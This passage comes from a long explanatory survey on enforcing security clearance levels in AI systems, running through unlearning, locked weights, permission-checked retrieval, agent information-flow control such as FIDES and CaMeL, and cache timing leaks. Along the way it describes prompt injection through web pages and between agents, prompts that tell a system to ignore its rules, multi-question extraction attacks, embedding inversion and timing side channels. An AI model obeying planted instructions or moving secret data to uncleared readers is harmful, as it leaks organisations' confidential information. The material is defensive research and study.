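To test the result, the researchers turned off an article's sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. They then checked whether the model still gave a higher probability to the correct answer than to plausible wrong ones.

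| Kind of fact | After turning off the article's sinks |
|---|---|
| Stated only in that article, and impossible to infer | Mostly lost |
| Stated only in that article, but possible to infer | Kept |
| Stated in several articles | Kept |

A model retrained without the article behaved the same way, so this is the expected result of removing a single article. Removing one article would not protect the Lindau date, which appears in hundreds of documents. To protect it, the engineers would have to give all of A's Secret documents the same sinks. Ghosal and colleagues did something similar with the Harry Potter books, and the removal withstood an attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten training steps.

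This method also depends on good labels. It builds on *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which found that separation became much weaker when copies of the same text often had different identifiers. In an office, that could happen whenever someone forwards a Secret memo and files the copy under another label.

### A key that rearranges the weights

GRAM's operator has to keep the restricted modules on its own servers or leave them out of any copy it releases. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Tiered Language Models, which are meant to let a developer publish all of a model's weights while reserving some of its abilities for authorised users. A secret key lists pairs of components to swap between layers, and these components make up about 5% of the weights. The published model works normally without the key, and a user who has the key can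 make the swaps to get a second model from the same weights.

Swapping parts of an ordinary finished model would ruin it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start. In the first stage, both learn from public text. Only training the rearranged model changes the swappable weights, so the public model learns to depend on the other weights. In the second stage, the developer freezes the other weights and trains the swappable ones on private data in the rearranged order. A penalty keeps the public model's predictions close to what they were before. If the developer runs the rearranged model only once every 20 steps, the first stage takes about 5% more compute than normal.

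With the key, a model with 650 million weights learned Spanish from private data, while the public arrangement didn't improve at Spanish. In a test closer to an organisation's needs, a model with 180 million weights memorised facts from 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

The assumed attacker has all the weights, a much stronger position than Maria's. El Feghali and colleagues let this attacker fine-tune the public model on half of the biographies, but after 100 passes through them the model still couldn't produce a single fact from the other half. A random part of the key was useless until it included more than 90% of the swaps. The attacker could partly identify the swappable weights from their size, but their size didn't reveal how to rearrange them.

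These are good results for small models, but the researchers offer no cryptographic proof and did not test the method against an attacker who searches systematically for the key. If Jonas gave the key to someone who had downloaded the weights, nobody could cancel it, whereas an organisation that keeps its model on a server can change his password.

### Adding a lock instead of removing knowledge

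*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a scheme for companies that sell features of a chatbot separately. Each adapter makes the model refuse one feature, such as mathematics, unlike adapters that supply restricted knowledge. The software attaches the adapters for the features a customer hasn't bought. Unlike schemes that put a key in the prompt, this one gives customers no password to share.

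To make each refusal hard to bypass, training repeatedly searches for the small change to the model's activations that would be most effective at making the model answer, then trains the adapter to refuse despite that change. Combining several adapters at first made the model refuse everything, sometimes by writing "Sorry, sorry" over and over. He and colleagues solved this by limiting the combined adapters' strength in each layer to about that of the strongest single adapter.

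In the main tests, the models solved none of the problems in a locked feature. Unlocked features mostly worked as before. However, locking general knowledge lowered one model's accuracy in mathematics from 28% to 22%, because the general-knowledge test also contains mathematics. The attacker could only send prompts to the service but could practise on an identical copy. The strongest attack succeeded 3–5% of the time, compared with 68–97% against models locked with a password.

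That is probably good enough for a company selling mathematics help, because a customer who has to try 20 times to get one free answer may as well pay. It is less suitable for protecting the closure plan, because the model still contains everything it has learned and one answer is enough to reveal it. The scheme is also dangerous when it fails, because the user gets the locked feature if a fault prevents the software from attaching an adapter. In GRAM, a fault that prevents a module from loading only makes the model less knowledgeable.

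### Could the parts represent ranks?

Roland and colleagues tested parallel subjects that could be combined in any way. El Feghali and colleagues tested a ladder of ranks, using three keys that each rearranged a different 5% of the weights. A user at the second level applied the first two keys, so they also had everything available at the first level. The model learned German at the first level, Turkish at the second and Spanish at the third, and kept the earlier languages as it learned the later ones. Neither experiment combined ranks with parallel subjects.

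In principle, GRAM could represent all nine labels in Maria's organisation with a Public core and eight modules, well under the 20 in the story test. The rules for reading and writing files would then apply to training. A batch could run through every part whose label its own label dominates, but could change only the module with its own label. A (Secret, {A}) document would therefore use the core and four modules, but change only its own module. Maria's questions would use the core and two modules, none of which had been trained on the closure plan.

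Roland and colleagues switched on only one module for each labelled batch, so nobody knows how well such a stack would learn. There may also be too little text to train it. In their 800-million-weight test, each module had about 40 million tokens to learn from, roughly 30 million words. If A's 500 Secret documents average 1,000 words, they contain half a million words, and the few joint papers labelled (Secret, {A, B}) would contain far fewer.

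Switching off a module also doesn't restrict what the model can read. Shilov and colleagues expect that someone could restore a missing ability by putting the necessary information in the prompt. If the software placed the closure plan in Maria's context window, the assistant could tell her the date even if every module that had learned it was switched off.

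## How are levels enforced on documents that a model looks up?

An organisation can train a model only on public text and use retrieval for everything else, which avoids the problem of separating what the model has learned. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) cites an estimate that 30–60% of companies' AI uses rely on retrieval.

The model's weights stay Public, so everyone can use the model, and each document keeps its own label. If an official raises A's cost review from Confidential to Secret, an administrator changes one entry in a database, and the model can't look up the review when it answers Maria's next question. The same change required training a replacement for A's fine-tuned model.

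The system has to check permissions before a document's text reaches the model. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) assume that a model may repeat anything in its context window. Methods like PERMIT can hide part of a text that is already in the context window, but they sometimes fail.

### From Maria's question to an answer

When someone files a document, software splits it into passages of a few hundred words, copies the document's label onto each passage and calculates the passage's embedding. The closure plan might become 30 passages, all labelled (Secret, {A}).

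When Maria asks which factories will close next year, the login service confirms who she is and the software looks up her clearance. It sends the clearance to the database separately from her question. The software then calculates an embedding for the question and looks for passages that meet two conditions:

relevance(question, passage) > θ, and clearance(Maria) dominates label(passage),

where θ is the lowest relevance worth returning. The two conditions are unrelated. The closure plan is probably the most relevant document in the store, so a search that considered only relevance would put it first.

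The five best permitted passages go into the context window, and the model replies that it found no announced closures. The answer and the log entry are labeled (Confidential, {A}), assuming some of the passages came from A's Confidential files. If Jonas asks the same question, the search also returns the plan, and he learns about Lindau from the same model.

Arceo and Narsing tested a permission check on document retrieval using three invented tenants (departments or customers that share one system), each with 100 documents. Without the check, 98–100% of the questions aimed at another tenant's files retrieved at least one forbidden passage; with it, none did. They also tried 90 prompts that impersonated someone or told the system to ignore its rules. These retrieved forbidden text 62–80% of the time without the check and never with it, because the database doesn't follow instructions in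 the question. The check took about 19 milliseconds, while the model took several seconds to answer.

The check has to run on the organisation's server. If it runs in a program on Maria's computer, she can alter the program or send her question straight to an unprotected search.

### Where should the software check?

| Place | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Search only the collections the user may read | Needs a collection for every label |
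| Inside the database | Consider only permitted passages | Needs a database that can filter while it searches |
| After retrieval | Find the best passages, then discard forbidden ones | Can discard everything it found |
| On the finished answer | Look for forbidden content in the text | Misses paraphrases |

Checking before the search suits an organisation with few labels. Maria's organisation has nine labels, and the software would search three collections for her: the Public documents, the company-wide Confidential documents and A's Confidential documents. A company that keeps a separate access list for each file would need far too many collections, so it has to filter inside the database.

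Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared two designs on 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. In the first, the application searched the embeddings, looked up the permissions separately and merged the results. With simulated bugs in the merging code, 2 of 1,000 queries leaked another tenant's data. In the second, one PostgreSQL database stored both the embeddings and the permissions and checked both for each row in a single query, and none of the 1,000 queries leaked another tenant's data.

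The 0.2% depends on which bugs were simulated, so it doesn't measure how often real systems leak. The paper's query also contains the permission conditions itself, and a programmer could forget to include them. PostgreSQL's row-level security addresses this by letting an administrator write the rule once, which the database then adds to every query.

Filtering after retrieval can be just as safe if the code is correct, but it makes the search worse. Suppose the software fetches the 25 most relevant passages and all 25 come from Secret papers about closures. It discards them all and Maria gets nothing, even though the 26th passage was a Public press release that would have helped her. In Arceo and Narsing's test, this kind of filter found all the passages it should have when the store held 100 passages, but only 10% when it held 1,000 and 0.2% when it held 50,000. The passages were artificial,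 so real figures will differ, but the problem grows with the amount of forbidden material. Maria may also infer from an empty result that something is hidden.

*Protection Is Not One Event*, an October 2026 survey of 118 studies by Liu, Wang and colleagues, concludes that late checks are much riskier than early ones. It cites a study by Namboothiri in which fetching documents before filtering them exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. "Exposed" here presumably means that the text reached the application before the filter ran, since Arceo and Narsing's late filter let nothing through to the user.

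The last chance to enforce levels is to check the answer itself. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. It completely stopped long word-for-word copying, but an attacker who adapted each question to the previous answer still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model in three questions. The figure was only 3.3% after the first question, so a test with single questions would have missed most of the leakage.

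### When the permissions aren't clean

Database rules work so well in these tests because every document has a correct label that a program can compare. The survey also covers systems that work out permissions from ordinary language. One of them, ARBITER, used AI to decide which documents suited a person's role. Its F1 score was 0.89, below the 0.93 to 0.94 of a simple fixed filter. A filter for questions about confidential company information caught only about 74% of them when users left out the project's name.

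Missing labels cause leaks too. Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels in their experiment and let the software treat unlabelled documents as open to everyone. The models then copied protected text word for word in 9.4–12.5% of cases.

Published results probably overstate how well these defences work. Of the 118 studies, 108 reported that their method improved protection, but only 11 tested it against an attacker who could ask several questions and learn from the answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. Of the 56 defences it reviewed, 19 dealt mainly with access and confidentiality, and only two of the 56 were designed for attacks spread over many unknown questions.

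### Copies that lose their label

A retrieval system makes many copies of a document, and each copy needs the document's label. If the program that splits the closure plan into passages keeps the text but drops the label, the database has nothing to check. Arceo and Narsing therefore attach the label when the document enters the system and don't allow later changes to who owns it.

Attackers can train a model to turn embeddings, which are lists of numbers, back into text. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which the recovered text scored 83 out of 100 for similarity to the original. Encrypting the embeddings in a way that still allowed searching reduced the score to 12. When a document is deleted, some databases only mark its embedding as deleted, so an attacker with access to the index can still read the embedding until someone rebuilds the index.

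Protecting the store can also make it less useful. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval, points out that the search may need personal details to find the right passage. An organisation that removes names from its files may have trouble finding a particular employee's contract.

A summary is a new document, so software has to give it a label. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that, since a July 2026 release, files generated by Microsoft 365 Copilot inherit the highest label among the data used. This matches the join when labels form a single ranking, but if Copilot combines Secret files from divisions A and B, neither file's label is strict enough for the result.

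Labels don't always carry over to other formats, such as audio. Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026) reports that Copilot's spoken summaries get the strictest label among their sources when a user saves them to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. Audio that stays in a Copilot notebook currently has no label.

### Permissions that are out of date

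An organisation can withdraw a right at once only if the search uses current permissions, but many search indexes keep their own copy of them. If Maria moves from division A to division B at nine in the morning and the index updates its copy at midnight, she can search A's Confidential files for another 15 hours. The delay was much shorter in Budigi and Sirigiri's test, where the two parts of the split system disagreed for an average of 3.5 milliseconds after each change, which hardly matters. Keeping documents and permissions in one database removes the delay.

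If Maria continues a chat from before her move, the passages she retrieved then stay in the context window and the model can still use them. The software therefore has to check their labels again at every turn. It also has to check a user's rights before reusing a stored answer, or Maria could receive one that it had saved for Jonas.

### Following links to forbidden documents

Some systems add a graph, in which records for people, places and projects link the passages that mention them. This helps with questions that need facts from several documents. Thornton cites a comparison in which graph search answered 86% of such questions comprehensively, compared with 57% for ordinary similarity search.

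Links between passages can bypass the permission check. If Maria asks about the cleaning contract for the Lindau factory, the search finds the contract, which she is allowed to read. The software then follows a link from the contract to the record for the factory, and from there to every other passage that mentions it, including the closure plan, which she is not allowed to read. The factory's record has no label because documents at every level mention the factory.

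Thornton measured how often this brought forbidden text into the context window. All the systems checked permissions during the first search.

| Collection | No graph | Graph, no further check | Graph, every record checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company documents | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Enron e-mails | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| US companies' annual reports | 0% | 9% | 0% |

The invented documents leaked this often in response to ordinary questions, with no attacker. Checking every record the software reached stopped the leaks and took less than a millisecond. The check also removed the unlabelled records, some of which might have helped the model. On the invented documents, it cut the context from about 110 items to 56, still far more than the ten that similarity search alone supplied.

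Liu and colleagues' survey describes this defence as vulnerable when 5–10% of the labels are wrong, but Thornton reports no leaks with up to 5% of the sensitivity ranks wrong. Thornton's test also checked which tenant owned each document, and those entries were still correct. Correct tenant entries would keep tenant A's files from tenant B's staff, but they can't stop a Secret memo mislabelled as Confidential from reaching Maria, who works in A.

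The links in a graph need labels as well. Liu, Zhang and Wang found in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that graph systems may reveal less of the original text but are much more likely to reveal how people and things are connected. Maria could learn what she wanted to know from just a link between "Lindau" and "closure, March".

### What workplace assistants exposed

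An assistant can follow every permission and still show people things they shouldn't see. In December 2026, John reported in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that security experts took the risk behind the joke seriously. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to read, but that can be a lot. If a manager shared a folder of redundancy plans with the whole company by mistake, few people would come across it on their own, but an assistant would find it as soon as someone asked about redundancies.

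Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering". Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports a survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. The survey came from CoreView, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365 and so benefits when companies worry about this.

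Labels on files help only if a system enforces them. Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that Copilot may still be able to use a file marked "Highly Confidential". To prevent this, the label has to restrict what users can do with the file, or an administrator has to write a rule that excludes it from Copilot. Even with such a rule, Copilot's citations can show file titles, and a title like "Lindau closure, March" reveals confidential information by itself.

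Old files often have no label. Microsoft now offers a policy that adds a default label to them, but each organisation can have only one such policy, covering at most ten sites (Redmond, 2026, *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest*). Microsoft also plans a control, expected in January 2027, that would keep sensitive but unlabelled files and e-mails out of answers from its Cowork assistant (Windows Forum, 2026, *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails*).

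A rule can also fail after an administrator has set it up properly. In early 2026, a fault in Copilot Chat led it to summarise e-mails whose confidentiality labels should have kept them out of its answers. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft identified the fault on 21 January and blamed a "code issue". The fault affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders but not inboxes, although sent messages often include the e-mails they reply to.

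Microsoft told the BBC, in a statement that GMX reprinted, that the user had written the e-mails in question and that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorised to see". It said it had sent a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) says that the fault led to privacy breaches, but Microsoft's account is narrower. The check on what the assistant may process failed, but users could still read only what they were authorised to see. Organisations that used labels to keep their most sensitive text away from the assistant lost that protection until Microsoft repaired the fault.

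### What can training supply that retrieval can't?

Retrieval gives the model only a few passages, so a poor search limits how good the answer can be. Another paper titled *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), about knowledge graphs, tested questions about what one named company had said about one kind of risk. Although each answer was in a single document, searches of a large collection returned passages about the right risk from the wrong companies. According to the paper, filtering by each company's identification number should fix this.

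A better filter doesn't help when the answer is a pattern spread across thousands of documents. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 could often identify cities whose names Treutlein and colleagues had disguised, but it essentially failed when given the examples in its context window instead. Current models can read far more text and reason before they answer, so the gap between the two methods has probably narrowed. But someone still has to find the right documents first, and a search for "factory closures" won't return a shift plan that stops in March.

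Retrieval sometimes works better than fine-tuning, as it did in Wutschitz and colleagues' test on journal articles. An organisation can also use both, fine-tuning the shared model on Public documents to teach it the house style and keeping all documents with higher labels in the document store.

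## How can information move down a level after access was granted?

Permission checks on retrieval control which documents the software may fetch for Jonas, but not what happens to their contents afterwards. Jonas is allowed to read the closure plan, so the software puts it in the model's context. If the assistant is an agent that can send e-mail, it can then send the closing date to anyone. Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing information to a lower level was meant for this situation, but to enforce it the system has to determine the label of the agent's output, which may combine text from many sources over dozens of steps.

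### An e-mail from Jonas to Maria

Suppose Jonas, who is cleared for (Secret, {A}), asks his agent to compare the timetable in file 214, the Lindau closure plan, with the notice periods on a law firm's public website. He also wants the agent to then e-mail Maria, who is cleared only for (Confidential, {A}), to ask for a staff list. The request for a list isn't secret, but the agent might add that Jonas needs it before the factory closes in March.

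The system has to track how secret the agent's context is and whether all of the text in it comes from trusted sources.

| Step | Secrecy of the context | All text trusted? | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas gives the task | (Public, ∅) | Yes | Nothing |
| The agent opens the plan | (Secret, {A}) | Yes | Allow it, because Jonas may read the plan |
| The agent requests the web page | (Secret, {A}) | Yes | Check the request, which goes to an outside server |
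| The page arrives | (Secret, {A}) | No | Mark the context as untrusted |
| The agent writes a draft | (Secret, {A}) | No | Label the draft (Secret, {A}) |
| The agent tries to send it to Maria | (Secret, {A}) | No | Stop it |

A web request can leak text from the plan, even though it looks like reading. The outside server receives the address the agent asks for, and that address can contain the text. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project on agents that run commands on a computer, therefore treats every web request as sending data. The agent can avoid the problem by fetching the page before it opens the plan.

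The draft does no harm while only people cleared for it can open it. The system has to stop the agent from sending it to anyone else, even if the draft contains only the request for a staff list, because the software can't tell whether the plan influenced the wording.

A second danger is that somebody may have hidden instructions in the web page for the agent to send Jonas's files to a stranger. This is called prompt injection, and most research on controlling agents is about preventing it.

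### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels every piece of data, combines the labels when data mix, and checks the combined label before each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind. Each file or web page has one label for secrecy and one for trust. As with answers based on retrieved documents, the model's reply gets the join of the labels on everything in its context. Before the model uses a tool, such as e-mail, a program compares the labels with the rules for that tool.

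In the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, ordinary code outside the language model does this check. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) nonetheless criticises FIDES for leaving the enforcement to the model, which an attacker could mislead.

In FIDES, a secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers. The join of several labels is then the list of people who appear on all of them. If Jonas and the director may read the plan, and Jonas and Maria may read the staff list, only Jonas may read a text based on both.

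Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may act only if no untrusted text influenced the decision.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Two later Microsoft systems let a message out if it satisfies either rule. The reasoning is that if no outsider could have influenced the agent, the user probably wanted to send the message. This suits an office where owners decide who sees their files, but it's unsafe for mandatory levels. If Jonas's agent had never opened the law firm's page, its context would have contained only trusted text, and it could have sent Maria the closing date. But Jonas has no authority to declassify the plan, and a model can disclose information by mistake even without an attacker. An organisation with mandatory levels has to enforce the permitted-flow rule for every message. Kim and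 colleagues' software has a setting for this, though they expect it to interrupt users more often.

### Keeping the planner's context clean

An agent that takes on the label of everything it reads can soon do very little. FIDES therefore stores a document in a variable, a named container, if showing the document to the planning model would raise the context's label. The planning model sees only the variable's name. It can pass the variable to a tool or to a second, "quarantined" model, which reads the contents but has no tools. The second model's answer goes into another variable, labelled with the join of its sources' labels.

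This could solve Jonas's problem. The quarantined model compares the timetable with the notice periods, and Jonas receives the result as a Secret document. The planner has received only his original request, so it can write to Maria for the staff list without breaking either rule. If Jonas wants the e-mail to include a date from the plan, the system still has to block the e-mail.

The planner sometimes needs information from a document to choose the next step. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which leaves no room for a planted instruction. The restriction protects secrets less well, because a yes-or-no answer can still confirm that Lindau closes in March.

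Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in e-mails, files and web pages. The table shows how many tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
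| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks, and 16 more when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. But in these tests FIDES hid data only for being untrusted, not for being secret, so the results are good evidence about planted instructions but weaker evidence about an agent that carries Secret material to a lower level.

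FIDES controls the data an agent sends, but an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. If an agent reads the plan and then cancels Lindau's maintenance for April, people who see the cancellation can guess why. Noninterference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because the agent could hardly do anything at a lower level after reading something at a higher one. Their guarantee also doesn't cover what an observer could learn from timing.

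### Planning everything in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model extracts information from documents when the program calls for it. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A short policy written in code allows or refuses each tool call before it runs.

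Jonas's program would open the plan, fetch the page, have the quarantined model compare them, and send an e-mail. If the e-mail's text came from the comparison, the interpreter would block the e-mail because Maria isn't a permitted reader of that text. A planted instruction could distort the comparison but couldn't add a step to the program.

The disadvantage is that the planner has to settle on a plan before it reads any data, so it can't easily handle a request like "do everything on my to-do list". When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, which lets the agent choose its steps as it goes, completed 59 and let a few attacks through.

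Stronger models lose less performance when they have to plan in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents had to share. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' main finding was that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe when they work together. Suppose Jonas's agent summarises the law firm's page and asks an e-mail agent to send the summary. The first agent treats the page as untrusted, but the second receives the summary as part of its instructions and may obey any commands hidden in it. They call this boundary laundering. In their version, multi-CaMeL, agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, and the data keep their labels.

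Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The researchers switched off the policies on who may read what, so they tested only protection against planted instructions. Multi-CaMeL would also let an organisation enforce those policies across agents, if the labels are right.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks a program before it runs. An organisation could require that no program sends a message based on a Secret file without an approval step. CaMeLoT would then reject Jonas's program before it opened the plan, show the planning model how the program could break the rule, and ask for a new version. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when the program reached the e-mail step. Rules that depend on the actual data, such as who may read a particular file, still need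 checking while the program runs.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to control, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare branches for what might appear there. Their agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. False content on the screen could still steer an agent into the wrong branch, and the extra checks they tried didn't reliably prevent this.

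### Which instructions should an agent follow?

Besides preventing leaks, a system should stop untrusted text from directing privileged actions, such as sending e-mail or deleting files. This is Biba's rule applied to agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes it as a question of influence, since harmless-looking content can still cause an unsafe action. Developers also train models to follow a version of the rule, in which the system's instructions outrank the developer's, the developer's outrank the user's, and text in a web page has no authority. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), this kind of training lowered the success rate of attacks on a small Llama model from 4.2% to zero on AgentDojo's easiest tasks, and the model completed slightly more of its own tasks. But trained models can still fail. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*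 (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers bypassed a combination of instruction ranking and another trained defence every time. An organisation can use the training to reduce successful attacks, but it needs a check outside the model for important actions.

### When everything becomes Secret

Label creep, which raised the shared dictionary to Top Secret, also affects AI agents. If an agent reads one Secret file in the morning and keeps it in memory, everything it writes that day becomes Secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end result "label explosion", in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

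Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread through a group of agents. They generated thousands of tasks of linked tool calls and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that received sensitive data kept the higher label from then on. They measured the share of calls that an agent made while carrying that label.

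How the agents were arranged affected how far labels spread. If every message passes through a coordinator, the coordinator soon picks up the highest label and passes it to agents that never needed the data. Labels spread less when agents could talk to each other directly, but monitoring direct links takes a lot of work, since five fully connected agents have ten links and twenty have 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also limited the spread. In Jonas's organisation, one agent could handle Secret files while another wrote routine e-mail.

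No arrangement completely stopped labels from creeping upward, because some steps need the sensitive data. The simulation used no language models, so it shows how labels move under fixed rules but doesn't measure how much real work an organisation would lose. Gregory and colleagues conclude that organisations also need a safe way to lower labels.

Another remedy is to pass on fewer labels. If an agent has ten documents in its context but uses only two, its answer arguably needs only the labels of those two. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call. On an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real information flow in 3.9% of episodes. That error rate may be acceptable for reducing interruptions in ordinary office work, but with Secret files it would regularly cause leaks.

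*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each source. These estimates would be hard to apply to a closing date, which an e-mail can reveal in one word.

### Asking a person

If the label is too high and the software can't safely lower it, a person has to decide whether to lower it. Many agents already ask for approval before they act, but people start approving requests by habit. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its programming agent approve about 93% of requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

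Information-flow control can reduce the number of approval requests, because the agent needs approval only when an action would break a rule. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES that gives the planner the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. With OpenAI's o4-mini, this almost halved the number of approvals on AgentDojo, from 36.8 to 19.2, while the completion rate fell only from 75.7% to 73.2%.

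PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an e-mail contains ten tasks, the user can confirm once that it is genuine instead of approving ten actions. Vouching for the law firm's page would make it trusted, but the closure plan would remain just as secret. Kolluri and colleagues left out an option to declassify a whole document because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the recipient and the occasion. Instead, they ask the user to approve each message.

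Kim and colleagues built FLOWSH, which extends labels to the commands an agent runs on a computer. It tracks which files a command opens and which servers it contacts, and holds back any file changes until it has checked them. They tested it with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, running each three times.

| Data the task needed | Completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Completed without approvals |
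|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and confidential | 15 of 15 | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and confidential | 21 of 27 (77.8%) | 2.5 | 6 of 27 (22.2%) |

Jonas's task belongs in the last row because it needs both a secret plan and an untrusted web page. Most such tasks failed unless a person could approve exceptions. The results in the second row are better than they would be under mandatory levels, because FLOWSH let agents send confidential data if they had read only trusted text.

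In security tests of FLOWSH, none of 40 attacks succeeded when nobody could approve exceptions, even though the test assumed that an attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading a planted instruction. When the agent could ask for approval, its first request concerned the attack in 39 of 45 runs, so the user hadn't already clicked through harmless requests. But the test used an approver who always recognised an attack, and Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether the information FLOWSH displays helps real people decide correctly.

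Under mandatory levels, the approver also needs the authority to declassify. Jonas could send the blocked e-mail to a security official, who would need to see the exact text, its recipients and the documents it draws on. For a simple request, such as the staff list, he can instead ask in a new session at "Confidential, A", which has never contained the plan.

### Memory, logs and stored files

An agent's notes can carry a secret from one task to another. If the software saves "Lindau closes in March" from a higher-level task without a label, an agent working at Confidential may find it a week later. FLOWSH therefore stores the label with the file, so the label survives a restart. It also labels file names separately from contents.

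*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that keeps labels on everything it remembers. When a later task begins, the planner sees only a description of each stored item. The software retrieves the contents, with their original label, when a step needs them. This design stopped every attack on AgentDojo and all but 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. The checks lowered the completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on information from outside. An organisation with secrets to protect would also have to label the descriptions, since "closing date of the Lindau factory" reveals the closure.

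The log of Jonas's session needs the session's label too, so technical staff who use it to investigate faults need Secret clearances.

### Timing and shared caches

Servers save the intermediate results a model calculates from a prompt in the KV cache. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses those results and answers sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that servers usually look up saved results by the text alone, regardless of who sent it. A fast answer can therefore reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. *Mirage* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers recovered parts of other users' prompts from these timing differences.

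A label check on the answer would not notice this, because the answer contains nothing secret. The most direct fix is to give each user a separate cache, but then the server has to repeat calculations that users could have shared, such as those for the long standard instructions at the start of every prompt. Other designs, including *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026), isolate only some of the shared text. *Mirage* keeps sharing the cache but disguises the timing once it detects a pattern of requests that looks like probing.

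An organisation with levels could apply the Bell-LaPadula rules to the cache. A request at Secret could reuse results saved at Public, but the server would save new results from that request only in the Secret cache. Jonas's requests would then never speed up Maria's. Each level would also need its own share of memory, or heavy use at Secret could push out the Public results and slow everyone else's answers.

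### Training one model on another's output

Companies often train a small model on text written by a larger one. If the larger model has learned from Secret documents, its text can carry their contents into the small model. Removing every sentence that mentions a secret may not prevent this.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. The output contained no reference to cats, but when they fine-tuned a "student" model on it, the student sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal. They found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model.

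The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA adapters, so it may depend on how engineers train the student. The paper's experiments passed on a general preference, so they don't show that a student could learn a closing date from number sequences. But they do show that a reviewer can read all of the training data, find nothing objectionable and still miss something the student will learn.

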